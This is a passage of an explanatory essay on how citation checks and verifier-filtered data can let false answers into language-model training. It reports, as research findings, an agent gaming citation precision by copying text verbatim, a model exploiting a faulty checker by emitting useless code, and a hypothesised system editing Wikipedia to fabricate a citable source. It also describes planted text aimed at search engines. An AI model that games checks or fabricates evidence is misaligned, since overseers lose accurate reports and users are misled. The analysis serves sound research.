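The average F1 is 0.67 and all three citations point to real results, so the reward is 0.8. The formula has obvious weaknesses. A report whose citations are all real but irrelevant still gets 0.4 if every claim has one. Adding another platitude like "Ships use canals" would raise the reward in the example from 0.8 to 0.84. Because the judge reads all the text cited for a claim together, a useless citation beside a good one may not lower the reward, whereas ALCE's precision score would penalise it.

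Over the whole reinforcement learning stage, citation precision rose by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0 on a test of scientific literature reviews. The citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without it, the two versions performed about equally well, and the researchers attribute the gains to the rubrics. They switched the reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped helping and was slowing training. Citation quality later fell, so they switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The reward therefore seems useful mainly for keeping citation quality from falling while the model learns other things.

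The agent also gamed citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. DR Tulu's rubrics can counter this because, during training, a model compares the agent's latest reports and adds new rubric points, including penalties for bad habits it detects.

Shao and colleagues also tried ordinary self-training. The fine-tuned agent wrote two to four reports per request, and they kept those that scored above 0.6 for both rubric coverage and citation precision. Training on these reports improved the agent, but reinforcement learning then produced worse results than when it started from the original agent. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that filtering made the reports more alike, which left less variety to learn from. GopherCite's developers suspected that their own reinforcement learning had also made outputs more alike.

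DR Tulu's citation reward pays for support even if the claim is false. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, avoid this by rewarding citations only when the final answer is right. Their method applies to questions with several hidden steps, such as "Which city lies at the northern end of the canal whose builder later failed in Panama?" A model first breaks the question into single facts. To earn credit for a fact, the agent has to name the people, places or things involved (here de Lesseps and the Suez Canal), cite pages that support the fact, and connect it to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward is

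0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × evidence

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and "evidence" is the share of facts that earn credit, divided by the highest share among the attempts at that question. A right answer with no evidence earns 0.7, one with the best evidence earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, so that the agent can't win by citing everything.

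This made the agents better at finding answers. On four sets of hard search questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.8% correct, compared with 27.8% when training rewarded only the final answer. For a 30-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 38.2% and 35.6%. An agent rewarded only for its answers can succeed with a lucky guess or by using half the clues, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these habits fail on harder questions. The citations may not be the main cause of the improvement, since the agent also had to name every intermediate step.

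None of these rewards measures whether the model used the passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose running the planting test during training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. This needs no judge model and would take little compute, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Because they always plant the words at the end of a passage, a model might just learn to ignore the last few words of each passage.

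### When it matters which passage the model used

A developer who wants only true statements in the training data can argue that it doesn't matter whether the model read an answer in a source or remembered it. If a reliable page gives 1869 as the opening year, that answer is true either way.

The reply is strengthened by the fact that an answer the model did not take from the page can be better evidence than one it copied. Suppose a model's remembered answers are right 70% of the time, web pages are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the model and the page will agree on the right answer 630 times and on a wrong one 15 times, so 97.7% of the 645 answers the filter accepts are true. If the model copies its answers from the page instead, the filter accepts all 1,000,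 and only 90% are true, because the page's errors are checked only against the page itself. So citations that the model adds afterwards can give cleaner data, although less of it, provided the model didn't learn its errors from the same pages.

When the aim is to train a model to read its sources, it does matter which passage the model used. If the training answers come from memory rather than from the documents beside them, the model gets little practice in following a document that contradicts what it has learned. A support check keeps the answers where memory and document agree, which teach the model least about what to do when they differ. The problem would show up when a fact had changed since training and the model followed its memory instead of the document.

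Accurate citations also help developers correct the training data. If a page turns out to be false, a developer will want to remove the answers that came from it. If answers cited passages the model didn't use, the developer would delete sound answers and miss some of the bad ones.

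## When the source is wrong: false answers that pass the check

Menick and colleagues tested their model GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They collected two sets of ratings for the same answers. In one, raters saw the quotes and judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. In the other, raters saw each answer without its quote, beside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true of the real world and whether it was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

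| | Gopher without documents | GopherCite, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | not applicable | 59.3% |
| True | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| True and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

On TruthfulQA, GopherCite's answers, which come with evidence, were true less often than plain Gopher's because fewer of them were evasive. The benchmark counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. About 10% of Gopher's answers were true but uninformative, compared with almost none of GopherCite's. The share of answers that were both true and informative was nearly the same for both models.

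Filtering by the raters' verdicts would have kept more false answers than true ones. Only 22.4% of the answers were true, so even if the raters approved all of them, at least 37% of all answers were false but approved. Training data made from the approved answers would have been at most 38% true. The benchmark's writers chose questions that mislead people, so the share of answers that are false but approved is probably far lower on ordinary questions.

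When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted Wikipedia's article on the drink, which mentions the slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a fireman who does this. Raters marked both answers plausible and supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't true, but the training data did not cover slogans or fiction.

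Neither source was wrong. Wikipedia reports the slogan accurately, and the summary describes the novel. A strict reader applying the AIS test would probably reject both answers, because it would be odd to write "According to Wikipedia, drinking Red Bull gives you wings". The judge was therefore partly at fault in these two well-known cases.

Requiring a supporting quote also encourages false answers. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page in the search results denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, the system has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. It can then give a true answer that fails the check or a false one that a generous rater might pass. The system does better when a source explicitly denies the falsehood. Asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

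### Why WebGPT did better

WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues found that it beat GPT-3, its base model, on both measures at every size and with either of two prompts. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

They believe WebGPT learned to prefer reliable sources because Bing filters its results and OpenAI asked for trustworthy references in its instructions. Search filtering probably explains little of the gap between WebGPT and GopherCite, since GopherCite got its pages from Google. The instructions are a more likely explanation, because DeepMind's definition of support required only that the evidence be relevant and convincing, not that the page be reliable.

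Another difference that may matter as much is that OpenAI's raters counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge, so a true answer could pass even when no page contradicted the myth. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people. A rater could accept that answer without a page refuting the myth that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

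WebGPT's and GopherCite's scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end, which could remove a false claim. About 3% of the answers ended up empty and counted as true but uninformative. People graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automatic metric. WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3 is probably real, but the scores don't show that it was more than three times as truthful as GopherCite.

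WebGPT also repeated bad sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suspect this happened because TruthfulQA's questions differ from the Reddit questions used in training. They suggest training on questions chosen to cause such failures and looking closely at how raters judge the sources.

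### The errors that survive

The example of 100 sampled answers shows why source-backed errors (false answers that a retrieved document supports) matter more after filtering than before. The filter accepted 54 of the 60 true answers and 10 of the 40 false ones. In this example, 10 of the 40 false answers are source-backed errors, and the other 30 have no supporting source.

| | Sampled | Accepted | Share of the training data |
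|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 54 | 84% |
| False, and a source repeats it | 10 | 9 | 14% |
| False, with no source behind it | 30 | 1 | 2% |

Source-backed errors rise from 10% of the samples to 14% of the training data, and from a quarter of all errors to 90% of them. A judge that never misread a passage and found support for every true answer would raise the share of true answers in the data only from 84% to 86%. It would accept the 60 true answers but also the 10 source-backed errors, because those mistakes are in the documents.

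A second round changes little if the model reproduces its training data. The filter removes nearly all of the remaining unsupported errors, but it accepts true answers and source-backed errors at the same rate, so their ratio stays at six to one and the data can never become more than 86% true. The same filter now accepts 81% of all false answers, up from 25%, because the model has stopped making most of the mistakes that the filter can catch.

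Distillation then hides where the error came from. A support check establishes a claim like "According to this page, the Suez Canal opened in 1859". If developers train a closed-book model on the answer alone, the training example omits "According to this page". If GopherCite's answer about Red Bull were distilled this way, readers would see "wings" without the quote that they could have recognized as a slogan.

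Training can also increase the model's confidence in an error. Suppose seven of a model's ten answers give the wrong date of 1859, three give 1869, and the only page found also gives 1859. The filter keeps only the seven, so every training example for that question gives the wrong date. The model learns to give it almost every time, however unreliable the page was. A later check that measures confidence by repeated sampling would then score the claim close to 1.

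### Unreliable pages and source ratings

Some pages contain falsehoods or jokes. When a user asked about the lines on their palm, GopherCite's answer quoted a humorous article and called the user "a heartless pig". Raters judged that answer neither plausible nor supported, so people can catch satire when the tone is obvious. They are less likely to catch a common myth repeated on a serious page.

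The natural remedy is to rate the sources. In the example, suppose a rating rule removed six of the nine false answers that were accepted because a source supported them, but also removed 14 true answers. That would leave 44 answers, 40 of them true. The share of true answers would rise from 84% to 91%, but the rule would discard almost a third of the data.

A fixed list of approved sites would not be enough. Menick and colleagues note that even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and that no list could cover every claim of interest. A list also would not stop the model from misreading a good source, as in the Red Bull case.

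OpenAI used source ratings in training only indirectly, because it trained on raters' overall preferences between answers, not the ratings themselves. A bad source could lower an answer's reward by leading a rater to prefer the other answer. But the reward model did not have to learn which sources were bad, and a well-written answer could still win with a poor source.

### True quotes, misleading answers

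A model can mislead by quoting accurately but selectively. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others failed to replicate it. Every sentence in such an answer passes the support check, even though the answer omits the failed replications.

If the rule requires only one supporting page, searching more widely makes a false answer more likely to pass. Suppose one page in 20 on some subject supports a false claim. A program that reads one page at random has a 5% chance of finding support for the claim. The chance rises to 40% if it reads ten pages and 96% if it reads 64. Measuring the share of relevant pages that support the claim would be safer than stopping at the first supporting page, though a popular myth can pass that test too.

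The wording of a question can also steer the search. Nakano and colleagues picked ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For fortune cookies, the neutral question was who invented them, and the affirming one was when the Chinese invented them. WebGPT's answers tended to be inaccurate more often when the question assumed the false belief. With only 60 questions, the evidence is suggestive at best. The models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models did so more consistently.

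An answer can be one-sided without containing anything false. When the researchers asked WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America and only four focused on another named culture. A support check would pass an accurate description of an American wedding. If such answers fill the training data, the model learns to describe weddings in general as American ones.

Searching for counter-evidence tests for cherry-picking more directly. Binary RAR's check for contradictions comes close to this during training, but its program searches with an existing answer, which probably returns more pages that agree with that answer than dispute it. Searching for the opposite claim would be a stronger test.

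Both teams propose debate as a further step, in which one model presents evidence for a claim, another presents evidence against it, and a person judges. The opponent could quote the failed replications that the first model left out. Debate could also help with claims that no single page states. For instance, the judge could accept the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher unless the opponent found one who was.

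The same rule would give the wrong result on the Red Bull question, where the opponent has nothing to quote either. Menick and colleagues therefore suggest letting models argue from common sense as well as from documents. Debate also gives little protection when every available page repeats the same mistake. Neither team trained its system with debate, so their papers give reasons to try it but no measurements of how well it works.

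### Pages that have gone out of date

Some sources were correct when written but are now out of date. The Suez Canal was 164 km long when it opened, and after several extensions it is about 193 km long. An old page with the shorter figure supports a false answer about the canal's current length.

A test can easily accept answers that are out of date. When OpenAI had new contractors compare WebGPT's answers with those from Reddit, the instructions counted an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all acceptable answers to the question of who the current US president was. This rule was fair to old Reddit posts, but it would be a bad filter for training data.

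A system that searches the live web can find a newer page when it answers a question. A closed-book model can't, so it keeps whatever was current when the developers collected its training data. Including the date in the answer partly solves this problem. "The canal was 164 km long in 1869" stays true even if the length later changes, and a support check can test both the date and the length.

### Pages written by models

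Models now write many of the pages that other models cite. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and collected the cited pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 pages, and Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged about 16% of them.

| Search engine | Cited pages flagged as machine-written |
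|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The real shares may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages in the audit, the overall figure would be about 23%.

These figures measure who wrote the pages, not whether the pages are accurate. A machine-written page may be accurate, but the concern for training is that it may contain the same mistakes as the model whose answers it is supposed to check. If a page and a model both got the date 1859 from the same text, they will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the date is right.

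The problem is likely to be worse on obscure subjects. Only 2.9% of the machine-written pages came from the 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and government websites. The rest came from more than 1,700 others. Allaham and Diakopoulos report concern among experts and journalists that search engines use such pages when authoritative sources are missing. Questions without authoritative sources are also the ones on which a model most needs outside evidence.

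Search engines can make the imbalance larger. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added well-written machine text, in the style of pages designed to rank highly, to a pool of documents. When this text made up 67% of the pool, it made up more than 80% of what the search returned. Answer accuracy stayed stable, which is reassuring about good machine-written pages, but a developer who watched only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence now came from models.

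Requiring a second, independent source would help with isolated errors. Suppose a second page supports 60% of the true answers the filter has already accepted and 10% of the source-backed errors. About 32 true answers and one false one remain, so the data are 97% true. If the second page copies the first, it supports all the same answers, and the requirement removes no errors.

Two websites aren't necessarily independent sources, because both can publish text from the same model or press release. AI judges can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. A strict two-source rule would also reject true claims that appear on only one good page. FActScore, VeriScore and Binary RAR don't require independent sources, so the experiments with them don't show how much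 a model would gain from the rule.

### Text planted to influence models

Some people publish text to influence what AI systems repeat. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that promote machine-written "best of" lists ranking their own products first. A support check won't catch such a claim, because the page does support it.

The defence has to come earlier, when the search program decides which pages to return. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added deliberately harmful pages. With BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, about 19% of the harmful content got through. Rankers based on language models let less through. The experiment tested retrieval, not training. Damage from training would last longer, because removing a planted page from a search index corrects the next answer but not a model that has already learned the claim.

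A model could even write the source it cites. Nakano and colleagues describe how a system with access to web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reference that looks reliable. Reinforcement learning would encourage this if it earned a reward. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow links, but greater for more capable systems.

### Do errors grow from round to round?

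In the example of 100 answers, source-backed errors stop growing at 14% because the filter accepts them exactly as often as true answers. If it accepted them more often, they would keep growing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding condition for reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm used for Binary RAR. Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. It changes over time at the rate

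dp/dτ = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²

where J = t − f

Here t and f are the acceptance rates for true and false answers, η sets the speed of learning, and s is the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and added random mistakes to the checks. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the theory predicts.

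The equation applies to each question separately, so a high average J does not protect every question. Over all 100 answers, J is 0.9 − 0.25, or 0.65. For a question where the only false answer is one that a source repeats, J is zero. For a question like the one about Red Bull, it can be negative. Suppose 60% of the model's answers to such a question are true, but only 30% of the true answers have a page that can be quoted in support, compared with 90% of the false ones. After filtering, 33% of the remaining answers are true. If the model reproduces the filtered data after each round, the true share falls to 14% after the second round and 5% after the third.

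Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more optimistic result for ordinary training on filtered data. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the output of other models. In their theory, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering stays below

p* = 1 / (1 + f/t)

This threshold is the error rate at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. With the example's acceptance rates, it is 78%, well above the actual error rate of 40% before checking. The theory therefore predicts a perfectly accurate model, even though 16% of its training data are wrong.

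That prediction depends on assumptions that rarely hold for facts. The theory describes a simple classifier with unlimited data, in which one rule determines every label, so correct examples can offset wrong ones. But learning the opening dates of other canals doesn't correct a wrong date for Suez. Feng and colleagues also assume that the filter's decision on each example is independent of the others, but one popular page can cause the same error in thousands of answers.

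Their experiments still give good reason to filter. On a matrix problem and on news summaries, models trained on unfiltered output did worse than the model that had produced it. Selecting among the outputs, even imperfectly, could reverse this. Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting Llama 2's summaries, so a stronger model was not always a better filter.

Mistakes that all point in one direction are closer to what a wrong source causes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that repeatedly estimates some unknown quantities and trains on the estimates that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own belief about the right values, which may be slightly wrong. With plenty of accepted data in every round,

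D_k ≤ ρ^(2k) × D_0

where D_k is the model's average squared distance from the verifier's belief after k rounds, and ρ is a constant below 1. The model ends up with the verifier's belief, whether or not it is true. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose a model's estimates of the canal's length average 210 km, and the verifier relies on old pages that give 164 km. If each round closes 30% of the gap, the average falls to 196 km, then 187, 180 and 175. The first round brings the model much closer to the true length of 193 km, but every later round takes it further away. A developer who tested the model only after the first round would conclude that the filter worked.

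Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in their experiments too. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated best. With a strong verifier, the model came close to the quality of one trained on 60,000 real images, but with weak verifiers it stopped improving early or got worse. They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, and its scores rose and then levelled off. But they selected the summaries by comparing them with human-written ones, so this experiment doesn't test a verifier that relies on false information.

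*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that sufficiently tight checks shrink the effect of the starting model's errors by a constant factor each round. This would help remove a date the model had made up, but the result doesn't show that checking would remove a false date that appears in the documents used for the checks.

A check's mistakes do more harm when the model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Moderate rates of random mistakes mostly slowed learning. When the check consistently accepted nearly right answers, by about the 50th step it was accepting almost every answer, and learning stalled at a lower level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write useless code. Gupta and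 Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless check.

A single false web page is unlikely to cause a collapse like that, because it can earn the model rewards on only a few questions. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions tend to reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount. In one maths experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72%, compared with 76% with normal rewards. The model could still learn methods from the other questions, but that helps much less with isolated facts. Cherry-picking is more dangerous than a single bad page, because a model that learns to find one convincing quote and accept the question's premise can earn rewards on almost any subject.

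These theories assume that what the verifier accepts as true stays fixed, but the web changes as people publish what models write. If a model is trained on a false date and people publish text in which it repeats that date, the next round of checking will find more support for it. As more documents repeat the model's errors, they become less useful for correcting it. Developers can prevent this by checking answers against a fixed collection that predates most machine-written text, but more of its pages will be out of date, including ones that give the canal's length as 164 km.
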